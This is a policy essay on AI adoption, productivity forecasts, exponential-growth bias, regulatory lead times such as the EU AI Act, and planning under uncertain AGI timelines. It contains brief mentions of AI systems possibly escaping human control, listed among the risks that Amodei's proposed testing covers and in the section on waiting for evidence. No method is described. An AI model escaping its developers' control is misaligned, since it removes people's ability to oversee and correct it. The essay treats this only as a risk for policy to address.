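AI has spread quickly among individuals and more slowly through firms. Surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 55% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, up from 45% a year before. That autumn, about a tenth of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The share rose to nearly a fifth when the Bureau changed the question to cover any business function.

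How much people use AI matters more than whether they use it at all. Bick and colleagues found that workers used it in 5.7% of their work hours, up from 4.1% nine months earlier, and that it saved them time equal to about 1.6% of all work hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AI to assist with 18% of work hours by 2030. If the share kept growing at the same percentage rate as in those nine months, it would pass 18% in the spring of 2028.

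Time saved doesn't automatically become output, and people misjudge how much time they save. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and suggested that the upward part of the J-curve had begun. That could be right, but productivity figures vary a lot from year to year, and 2025 also brought a large downward revision of job numbers, which raises measured output per worker whatever the cause.

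The effects on employment are disputed too. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to show in August 2025 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other jobs. The Budget Lab at Yale saw no clear disruption in the overall mix of occupations, and a Danish study of 25,000 workers by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found practically no effect on earnings or hours. These results can all be true, since young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce and firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may also explain some of the 13% fall.

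### What economists expect

Economists' forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity differ greatly because they make different assumptions about two quantities. The gain is roughly the share of the economy's work that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on that work.

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would profitably take on about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points per year, about ten times as much. Goldman Sachs had forecast in 2023 a gain of 1.5 points a year for the decade after AI becomes widespread.

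Acemoglu's first input already looks low. After three years, Americans were using AI in 5.7% of their working hours, though AI was not necessarily doing all the work in those hours. His larger assumption was that AI would keep doing roughly what it did in 2023. If AI instead did half of all work at half the cost, the same formula would give a gain of 25%, or a little over 2% a year. That would be an extraordinary boom, but far short of the explosive growth that some AI researchers expect. Explosive growth would require AI to speed up research itself, which the formula leaves out.

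### Revenue that hasn't waited

AI companies' revenue doesn't fit well with the delays described so far. Epoch AI cites Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models are becoming more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Epoch AI considers revenue a possible counterexample because it grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than either group expected.

Revenue is decent evidence that customers find AI useful, but it isn't proof, because some customers are experimenting and some are start-ups spending their investors' money. Much of the demand also comes from programming, where the obstacles to adoption are lowest because the work is digital, computers can check much of it, and programmers don't need a regulator's permission to change their tools. Revenue from programming can therefore grow rapidly even if hospitals take a long time to adopt AI.

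OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion a year in revenue in July 2026. That is about 0.3% of American GDP, too little to show up much in national statistics even if customers get several times as much value as they pay for. At the 2025 growth rate, revenue would reach $480 billion in one year and $11 trillion in three, more than a third of the American economy. Growth will surely slow before then. But if it continues at that rate for even two years, the revenue alone will show up clearly in the statistics, long before most firms have had as much time to adapt as factory owners, who took decades to rearrange their machines.

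## Why leaders find fast projections hard to act on

A government that waits for AI's effects to appear in national statistics will have less time to respond than one that acts on a forecast. But most leaders find it hard to act on a forecast of rapid change. People have poor intuitions about exponential growth, and laws, budgets and power lines take years to put in place, while AI's time horizon doubles in months. Leaders also have some good reasons to doubt these forecasts.

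### Guessing where an exponential goes

Suppose an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. If the trend continues, it will reach about 22,000 five years later, because it multiplies by about 2.7 every year. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series like this by intuition. It wasn't unusual for two thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct answer.

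Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put the 1975 result into a formula. When a quantity really grows as e^(*bx*), people continue it as if it grew as:

(α × e^(β*b*))^*x*

Here β is the share of the true growth rate that people take into account. For most people it was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. The other term, α, is a general adjustment that varies from person to person and is usually close to 1. If α is 1, someone looking at the numbers above would predict about 400 and someone looking at a graph about 180, both lower than the 613 given by even a straight line through the last two points.

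When α is 1 and β is 0.2, every doubling time feels five times as long as it is. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, someone with this bias would think it doubles every 20 months. The 9.4 doublings from a 3-hour horizon to a work-year would then seem to take almost 16 years instead of about three.

The error is hard to correct. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that neither an explanation of exponential growth nor daily experience of it improved people's guesses. Seeing a longer series of data doesn't help either, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports that people also greatly overestimate the accuracy of their intuitive answers.

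The participants in *Intuition and exponential growth* were highly educated and knew that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, but they still underestimated it. They were especially bad at judging how much slower growth would change the outcome, though they did better when the experimenters described growth by its doubling time. In three years, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 512-fold, while one that doubles every seven months grows only 35-fold. A politician who underestimates what fast AI progress would do may also underestimate what slowing it would achieve.

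Changing how the data are presented works better than lecturing people. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht 21 series that fell instead of rising, with 30 seconds for each. Among the students asked to predict a later value, the median student's β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. The best quarter got the answers about right, but the worst quarter hardly improved. The other students, asked when the series would reach a given level, did better still. The correct answer was always 1980, and about three quarters of these students answered 1982 or earlier.

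One could invert AI's time horizon in the same way, so that nobody has to imagine an enormous number to understand the same forecast. At an 80% horizon of 3 hours, somebody would have to cut a 2,000-hour work-year into 667 pieces to hand it to an AI. If the horizon doubles every four months, the number of pieces falls to 83 after one year, ten after two years and one after a little over three.

Plotting growth on a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor, also helps people project it. In an experiment reported in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people used graphs of an epidemic to estimate where the curve would go. Their estimates were far too low on an ordinary axis and much closer on a logarithmic one.

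### Loans and the coronavirus

The bias seems to affect real decisions. In American household surveys of the 1970s and 1980s, interviewers asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase paid off in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 is likely to say 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month.

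Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used answers of this kind to measure each household's bias. More biased households borrowed more and saved less than less biased households that were similar in many other ways. They also used financial advice more and gained more from it. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, note that the more biased households had lower net worth but no more long-term debt relative to their income. These findings are correlations, and people who are bad at this question may be bad with money for other reasons.

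*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies that tested whether correcting these misperceptions changes which policies people support. The participants were Americans, and the studies ran in the second half of March 2020, when reported cases were doubling every three days.

In the first study, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the past five days. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they misjudged the outbreak's growth rather than its overall size. Conservatives made this error more than liberals did.

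In the second study, some participants first read three sentences explaining that cases kept doubling every three days and that many people forget this. Their guesses improved, and they supported social distancing more than the other participants. In the third study, participants saw the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Some had to make four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the others', and they supported distancing and a lockdown more.

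The third study is the most convincing, because both groups had the same facts and only one group had to work through them. The paper reports that the extra support was unlikely to be due to chance, but not how large it was. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed. Lammers and colleagues think theirs may have worked because the threat was personal and constantly in the news, which made people more ready to understand it. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports a similar success in Germany, also during the pandemic. A minister reading a briefing on AI may be less receptive than people were then.

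### How much of the experts' error is this?

Todd's explanation for his low forecasts fits the bias well. He had read a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as two points instead of a doubling. Timmers and Wagenaar suspected that their participants made much the same mistake, looking at the differences between numbers instead of the ratios.

Most AI forecasters don't rely on intuition, though. Cotra's January forecast was exponential but too low, because it used too slow a growth rate. The expert panel's error in forecasting METR's 80% time horizon also looks more like a wrong rate than a failure to understand doubling. The median expert expected the horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months, which implies a doubling time of nearly seven months. That is close to METR's trend since 2019, so the panel seems to have relied on the older, slower trend.

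The panel's dates for an eight-hour horizon are harder to explain. A straight line through 1.5 and 3.4 hours reaches eight hours in the summer of 2028. The median superforecaster also said 2028, so the superforecasters may have assumed linear growth. The median expert said 2030, which is later than the straight line gives, so exponential growth bias alone can't explain the experts' forecast.

Forecasters have also guessed too high on some tests, as AI Digest's participants and *AI 2027* did on SWE-bench Verified. These misses are only weak evidence against the bias, because a score with a maximum of 100% can't grow exponentially for long. Still, people who couldn't imagine rapid growth wouldn't have expected such high scores. The bias is probably a minor cause of the experts' errors. It may matter much more for the people they advise, because they often see one number and have no spreadsheet.

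### How long institutions take

Even a leader who understands the growth rate perfectly needs time to act on it. American federal agencies take about 100 days on average to hire someone, and they start preparing a budget about 18 months before the financial year it covers. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process.

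| What has to happen | Lead time | Doublings at 4 months each | Doublings at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a US federal employee | About 100 days | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Put money in a US federal budget | About 18 months | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Connect a new power plant to the US grid | About 5 years | 15 | 9 |
| Draft the EU's AI Act and start enforcing it on general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months | 16 | 9 |
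| Get a drug approved | 7 to 8 years | 23 | 13 |

The larger numbers measure only how much the world could change between a decision and its result. They aren't forecasts, since AI's growth rate may change long before 15 or 23 doublings have happened.

To allow for a long lead time, people have to start while AI still looks unimpressive. Suppose lawmakers want a law in force before AI's 80% horizon reaches a work-year, and passing it takes three years. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in that time, so they must begin when it is just under four hours. METR's measurement for Mythos in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. At that level AI can usually finish a morning's work, and few voters would think it urgently needs a new law.

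Governments can shorten lead times. China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and had them in force by mid-August, without needing parliamentary approval. In 2020 the United States authorised a coronavirus vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and Congress passed a relief package worth about $2 trillion within weeks. But thousands of people were already dying of the virus by then. Democracies can move very quickly once harm is visible, but that is little help when the aim is to act before the harm occurs.

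### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. A system that sorts job applications or marks exams, for example, would count as high-risk, and its maker would have to meet detailed requirements. This approach did not fit a model that can do all these things and has no particular purpose.

National governments started discussing general-purpose AI before the end of 2021, but the subject became urgent only when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that included duties for the makers of such models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn, but negotiators reached a deal in December. Under it, makers of general-purpose models would have to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most powerful models would also have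 to assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release. It then gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. GPT-4, the best model available while the Parliament was settling its position, had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes. In February 2026, six months before enforcement began, METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly 200 times as long.

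The EU AI Act's drafters knew that their rules could go out of date. They presumed that a model poses serious, wide-ranging risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but let the Commission change that figure without a new law. *What We Don’t Know About AI and What It Means for Policy* (Macgillivray, 2024) cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4. By that estimate, OpenAI had already used about twice the threshold before the negotiators agreed on it.

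The high-risk rules are the oldest part of the EU AI Act, dating from the 2021 draft, and have been the slowest to take effect. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but companies complained that they couldn't comply with requirements nobody had yet spelled out. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules until technical standards were ready, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

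Passing the AI Act faster might have made it worse. If the EU had passed the Commission's draft in 2022, the Act would have had no real rules for the kind of AI that now worries people most. The slow process left time to add them. That was partly luck, since ChatGPT appeared a year before the deal and could as easily have appeared a year after it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course cheaply but can't foresee the effects well enough to know what to change. Later the effects are obvious, but so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, planners had already built cities around cars by the time people understood what cars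 did to cities.

Fast progress makes the dilemma worse because it can shorten the time between the two stages. If a harm becomes clear only a year before it becomes hard to undo, a law that takes three years will be too late even if lawmakers start as soon as they see the harm.

A technology becomes hard to change because people use it, and the use of AI is spreading more slowly than its abilities are growing. A hospital that hasn't connected AI to its records can still decide how to do so. For harms that come from widespread use, such as job losses across an industry, governments may therefore have longer to act than a chart of time horizons suggests. They won't have that extra time for cyberattacks or an accident inside an AI company, since neither requires ordinary businesses to adopt AI.

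Macgillivray, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, recommends rules that don't depend on one prediction of how AI will develop. Nobody knew in 2024 whether powerful models would cost billions of dollars and belong to a few companies, or whether small teams would build good copies cheaply. One university-led team had made a fairly competitive chatbot for $300 from a publicly available model. A law written for a few large companies would fail if small teams could also build powerful models. Macgillivray would concentrate on harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests, and revise the rules as more becomes known.

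The model for flexible AI rules is American fuel economy law. In 1975 Congress set targets for cars without knowing whether manufacturers could meet them, and left the methods to the manufacturers and the Department of Transportation. Real-world fuel economy had almost doubled by 2022. But the standards also stagnated from 1985 to 2011, as Macgillivray acknowledges. A 26-year gap was tolerable for cars, but flexible rules for AI will only work if someone revises them often.

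### Amodei's case for waiting, then acting

According to Amodei's essay, Anthropic thought in 2023 and 2024 that AI might eventually escape human control or help people make biological weapons, but it didn't know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei argues that a detailed law written then would probably have created a lot of pointless paperwork and missed the most important dangers.

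His evidence is Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He writes that when the company fixes a list of requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter can take 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. Anthropic can rewrite its policy more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law.

Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws that would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Lawmakers could use that evidence to write narrower rules later. The company helped pass such laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei also saw a political reason for this approach, because it was hard to convince most policymakers that a technology resembling the latest consumer app needed anything stricter. California's history supports his view. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom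 vetoed SB 1047, a bill that Amodei had mixed feelings about and that would have imposed binding safety duties. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law.

By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here". The main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown how dangerous AI could be for cybersecurity. He now wants binding rules modelled on aviation. Independent testers would have to examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He thinks much harsher measures, like those for nuclear materials, may be needed later, but that it would be a mistake to get ahead of the evidence again.

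The argument is coherent, but it has a timing problem. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is likely if current trends last another year or two. On those estimates, a law that Congress took up in June 2026 could easily come after the AI it was meant for. Harsher measures that wait for clearer evidence would come even later. Amodei worries that recent government action is already at least a year behind, or at least three doublings at four months each. He hopes that visible risks and public anger will make Congress move much faster than usual.

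Amodei also has a business interest in these laws, because they would regulate the company he runs. A transparency law costs an AI developer much less than a law that can stop a product, so Anthropic's early position was convenient as well as principled. His present proposal is less convenient because it would let the government block Anthropic's own releases, although a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small rival.

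Amodei worries that if AI produces many more promising drugs, an approval system designed for a slower flow of weaker candidates could be overwhelmed. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept a computer simulation in place of an animal test or part of a trial, so that they don't spend years on that question after the simulations work. Preparing this way does little harm if the drugs come late.

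### When caution is reasonable

Leaders remember alarms that came to nothing. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Earlier AI researchers predicted human-level machines by 1978 or 1985, and neither prediction came true.

Acting on a false alarm can waste money, harm people and end careers. In 1976, after a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, the US government tried to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people had the injection. The pandemic never came, several hundred of those people developed a rare paralysing illness, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. The fibre companies that believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days made a similar mistake with their investors' money.

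These cases are a good reason to ask what the downsides of a measure would be if the forecast were wrong, but a weaker reason to reject the forecast. Past alarms about AI mostly came too early, but since 2021 forecasters have more often underestimated progress, so discounting every fast projection means relying on the older part of the record.

Another reason for doubt is that many of the boldest forecasts come from people with a commercial interest in AI. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that when the current budget was negotiated, people had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that the Commission now expected it in 2026. The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time, so a wrong forecast can affect spending for years. When a campaigner asked for the evidence, the Commission pointed to remarks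 by the heads of AI companies. That November, a group of scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim.

The scientists had a point about the sources. But the Commission could have cited METR's measurements or surveys of researchers, which also showed rapid progress or earlier dates, though nothing as definite as "next year". A leader who distrusts company forecasts can look for people who don't profit from the answer, but many of those people underestimated AI.

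### What happens when a date slips

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Ord warns that once a named year arrives, most people feel entitled to complain that the predicted event hasn't happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction.

Leaders are more likely to read a story with specific dates than a probability distribution. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*.

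The backlash against fast projections began well before 2027. GPT-5 disappointed many people when it came out in August 2025, and within days David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the "doomer narratives" of a rapid take-off had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said around the same time that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved. But the most likely year in *AI 2027* was more than a year away, and GPT-5's time horizon was slightly ahead of METR's long-run trend.

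Leicht predicted this reaction a year earlier in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (2024). He argued that policymakers would treat a pause in progress as proof that the warnings were false, and would then distrust both the policies and the people who proposed them. The reaction came after a product fell short of expectations, even though progress had not paused.

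The reactions of Sacks and Krishnan are weak evidence that a missed date destroys trust, because both already opposed heavy regulation of AI. GPT-5 may have just given them a better argument for a view they already held. By June 2026, the same administration had issued an executive order giving the government a somewhat greater role in AI, which Amodei welcomed. He credits policymakers' new openness to visible evidence, above all Mythos. If he is right, that one demonstration influenced them more than years of forecasts had.

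Leicht adds that a real pause in AI progress would be a bad time to lose interest. Chips would keep getting cheaper and companies would keep connecting AI to their products, so when progress resumed, it could be faster and spread sooner than before. He advises advocates to mention the possibility of a plateau in advance, and governments to hire people who can follow the technology whether progress continues or stalls. This advice is still sound, even though no such plateau has come.

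Forecasters can also protect their credibility by giving probabilities. In a 2015 experiment, the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn gave people a forecast and advice, then asked them to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Frequent false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more and made better decisions. This finding may not carry over to AGI, because a president gets only one chance with it and can't learn from daily feedback as a road crew does in winter.

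Acting on a forecast is politically difficult even when it comes with probabilities. Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 implies a 28% chance that AI will match the best human experts at nearly all mental work during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for later. A president who accepted those figures would have good reason to prepare, but would take the political damage now for something that will more likely than not happen under someone else.

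## Deciding without knowing the date

Odds by presidential term show when AI might arrive, but a leader choosing between measures also needs to know how each would turn out if AI came early or late. A 20% chance of an event is hard to act on if nobody can say whether a given policy would make it 10% or 30%. Sarma and colleagues think this missing information is one reason leaders have made so little use of forecasts. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the date would move if governments invested more in AI or reached an agreement about it.

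The definition of AGI also has to fit the decision. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from below, but on the way up the mist thickens so gradually that they can't agree when they entered it. A piece in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that AI had already reached AGI. For planning, Ord prefers a threshold at which AI would upset most plans, for instance by making half of all people permanently unemployable. A labour ministry could use that threshold, but an agency worried about AI-designed pathogens would need a different and probably earlier one.

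Ord also argues that the spread of dates should be wide. To be confident of a narrow range, a person has to believe that equally well-informed people who disagree have worse judgment. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks mixing the three is a reasonable approach. But mixing forecasts won't correct an error that the forecasters share, and since 2021 most forecasters have expected too little progress.

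### Two ways to misuse uncertainty

Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to hear that many dates are credible and pick the most convenient. Ord compares a policymaker who does this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider that outcome credible.

The other mistake is to wait until the experts agree. Ord doubts that they will agree until AI is already changing the world, and by then governments will have time only for knee-jerk responses, which are among the bluntest available.

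Waiting for clear evidence is less of a mistake with harms that build up slowly, such as job losses, than with the risk that an AI system escapes its makers' control, because the escape could be the first clear evidence.

### A measure that takes one term to build

Suppose a government can set up an agency to test AI models. The agency costs 1 unit, takes one presidential term to build, and prevents a loss of 10 units if AI arrives after it is ready. If AI arrives sooner, the money is wasted. By Kokotajlo's odds from early 2026, the chance that AI arrives is 28% this term, 35% next term and 37% later.

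If the government starts now, the agency will be ready in time with a probability of 72%:

0.72 × 10 − 1 = 6.2

If it plans to start next term, it will pay only if AI hasn't arrived by then, which again has a probability of 72%. But the agency will be ready in time only if AI arrives after the next term, which has a probability of 37%:

0.37 × 10 − 0.72 × 1 = 2.98

Starting now is better by 3.22. Almost all of that advantage comes from the 35% chance that AI arrives next term, when only a government that had started early would be protected. The 28% chance that AI arrives this term hardly affects the comparison, because neither choice would help.

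The calculation assumes that the government knows today how to design the agency. If *q* is the probability that an early design turns out to be useless, starting now is worth 7.2 × (1 − *q*) − 1, which falls below 2.98 once *q* exceeds about 45%.

Rules designed early can fail quickly. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. That threshold seemed sensible in the summer of 2024, but the following January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Had the bill become law, changing the threshold would have required another law.

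Designs that closely fit today's circumstances are also more likely to fail if AI comes late. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, different companies may be leading AI, and export controls on chips may have backfired by giving China 13 years to build its own industry.

Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts earlier since those odds, and many people expect AI much later than he does. The table adds two invented sets of odds, one for each direction:

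| Chance that AI arrives this term / next term / later | Value of starting now | Value of starting next term | Waiting is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 3.0 | 1.6 | 35% |
| 28% / 35% / 37% (Kokotajlo, early 2026) | 6.2 | 2.98 | 45% |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 8.0 | 7.1 | 10% |

Someone who expects AI to arrive late should still want the agency, but should start setting it up now only if they are fairly sure of the design. Someone who expects AI almost immediately has less to gain from the agency, which will probably open too late. The case for hurrying is strongest in the middle row, where AI is quite likely to arrive just after the agency opens.

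### What the example leaves out

Some of the simplifications make starting now look worse than it is. A half-built agency would have staff and test results, which would be useful if AI arrives early. The example also assumes that the next president will go ahead with the plan and that a later design will always work.

Other simplifications in the example favour starting now. It counts only the cost of building the measure, but a strict law can do harm every year it is in force. If a government requires licences for AI models ten years before any model is dangerous, people go ten years without the products that licensing keeps off the market. The date is also fixed in the example, whereas some measures are meant to change it.

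The largest omission is probably the 28% case, in which a president faces AI within the current term. Neither choice helps that president, and by December 2026 the term has only about two years left. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prioritize measures they can carry out quickly, because under the shortest credible forecasts many of the others won't be ready in time.

### Doing tolerably well in many futures

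Robust decision-making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed around 2000, lets people compare plans even when they can't agree on the odds. Analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for the ones in which it fails. They then change the plan so that it fails in fewer of them, and the decision-maker judges whether the remaining failures are worth preventing. Conventional planners instead pick the most likely future and find the best plan for it.

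Sarma and colleagues recommend the same principle for AI, and compare it to the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

One common way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best plan for that future would have done. The agency example is small enough to list every case. The table includes a fourth plan, which is to start now and build a second agency next term if the first one doesn't work:

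| What happens | Start now | Start next term | Start now, rebuild if needed | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives this term | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI arrives next term, early design works | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| AI arrives next term, early design fails | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AI arrives later, early design works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| AI arrives later, early design fails | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Worst case | 10 | 10 | 2 | 9 |

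Starting now and being willing to rebuild is never the best plan by much, but it is never much worse than the alternatives. On Kokotajlo's odds, waiting would beat it only if the early design had more than a 76% chance of failing. This depends on finding out within one term that the design has failed and on being able to replace it, but many governments keep agencies that don't work.

The table also shows a weakness in choosing by regret. Without the rebuilding plan, doing nothing has the smallest worst-case regret, at 9 against 10. A government that minimised its worst regret would therefore do nothing, even if it was sure that the early design was very likely to work and expected to gain about 6 by starting now. The mistakes listed for *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, include choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of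 one that does the most good. Regret is a good way to find where a plan fails, but deciding how much that failure matters still requires some sense of the odds.

### Hedging without betting everything

Hedging means devoting resources to a future that may not happen, because one would otherwise do badly if it did. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should give early AI somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, since the world is least prepared for it. But he worries that people who already work full-time on AI's risks may have gone from hedging against early AI to betting on it.

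Betting on early AI means giving up slow projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, counting the time to plan, sell, write and publish it. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. For projects that pay off in five to ten years, he guesses that the one that looked best before considering AI's arrival would still be best about half the time.

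Ord's examples include Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009 that now has more than 10,000 members, and AI governance, which was barely a field when Allan Dafoe described it to him ten years ago. These projects succeeded, but most new organisations and research fields don't grow like that. Ord also admits that work on AI safety may be worth more now than later, because fewer people are doing it.

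*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (MacAskill and Taylor, 2026) also questions the habit of concentrating on early dates. This can narrow the range of measures people consider. Someone choosing a career should also ask what they are unusually good at and what would happen without their contribution.

### Paying to decide later

Option value is the value of being able to choose later, when one knows more. In the earlier agency example, with a 50% chance that the early design fails, starting now is worth 2.6 and waiting is worth 2.98, so the government should wait. If a quick study costing 0.2 could reveal whether the design would work, the government would go ahead half the time and gain 6.2, and wait the other half and gain 2.98. The average is 4.59, or 4.39 after paying for the study, which is much better than either choice without it.

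Waiting keeps an option open only if the option doesn't expire. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, tries to separate work that can wait for better AI from work that can't. If AI is about to make drug discovery far faster, it will soon overtake the people who search for new drugs by hand today. But a treaty or a new institution may take years to negotiate, however clever the AI is. Countries will probably make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last important one has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

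Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources that superintelligence makes available to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. That is a good argument for negotiating early, but it also makes a deal hard to reach, because each country would have to trust the other to keep its promise after winning.

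### Which measures depend on the date

People often defend early preparation by saying that it does little harm if AI comes late and helps a great deal if AI comes soon. Sarma and colleagues take this seriously but also give the opposing argument that badly designed rules favour big companies that can afford lawyers, and may prevent people from using AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. The argument for preparing can also justify any amount of spending, since there is always some catastrophe that a little more money might prevent.

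Their way out is to sort measures by how much they depend on the date, and by what kind of evidence should prompt them:

| Measure | How the date matters | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts in government, testing of AI models, tracking of progress, international forums | Useful whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050 | Now |
| Security against dangerous abilities | Plan for the earlier credible dates | When tests show that an ability exists, before anyone sells it |
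| Research funding, training and computing infrastructure | Little, since these take years to pay off | Continuously |
| Help for displaced workers | Can follow events, if job losses build up over years | When effects appear, but with the systems built beforehand |
| Aggressive safety requirements in the near term | Make sense only if AI comes soon | Depends on the forecast |
| Leaving the labour market alone for now | Makes sense only if AI comes late | Depends on the forecast |

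When a government needs to act depends on whether it is responding to what a model can do or to the effects of its use. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody has bought it, so a government has to be able to test models inside the companies that make them. Retraining can begin after people lose jobs. But governments need years to expand unemployment insurance or find the money for it, and if AI took over many kinds of office work at once, there might be no new jobs to retrain people for.

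The third row is more controversial than its place in the table suggests. Sarma and colleagues want the United States to support AI research whatever the date, partly to stay ahead of other countries. Someone who thinks AI will soon be too powerful to control would say this policy depends on the date more than any other. Whether a measure is safe at any date therefore depends partly on which harm one fears.

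### Prepare, regulate, pause or adapt

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the ability to regulate well later. Under their plan, governments would require AI companies to report test results and security measures. Governments would also protect employees who warn of serious dangers, improve AI companies' security against theft, and hire far more experts. The burden on companies could be small. An abandoned Biden administration rule would have required about five companies to each send the government an email every few months.

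The best argument for this position is that it is useful under many different forecasts. A government with good information could run a crash programme if AI turned out to be an emergency and leave the industry alone if it didn't. Knowing more would also help it avoid overreacting.

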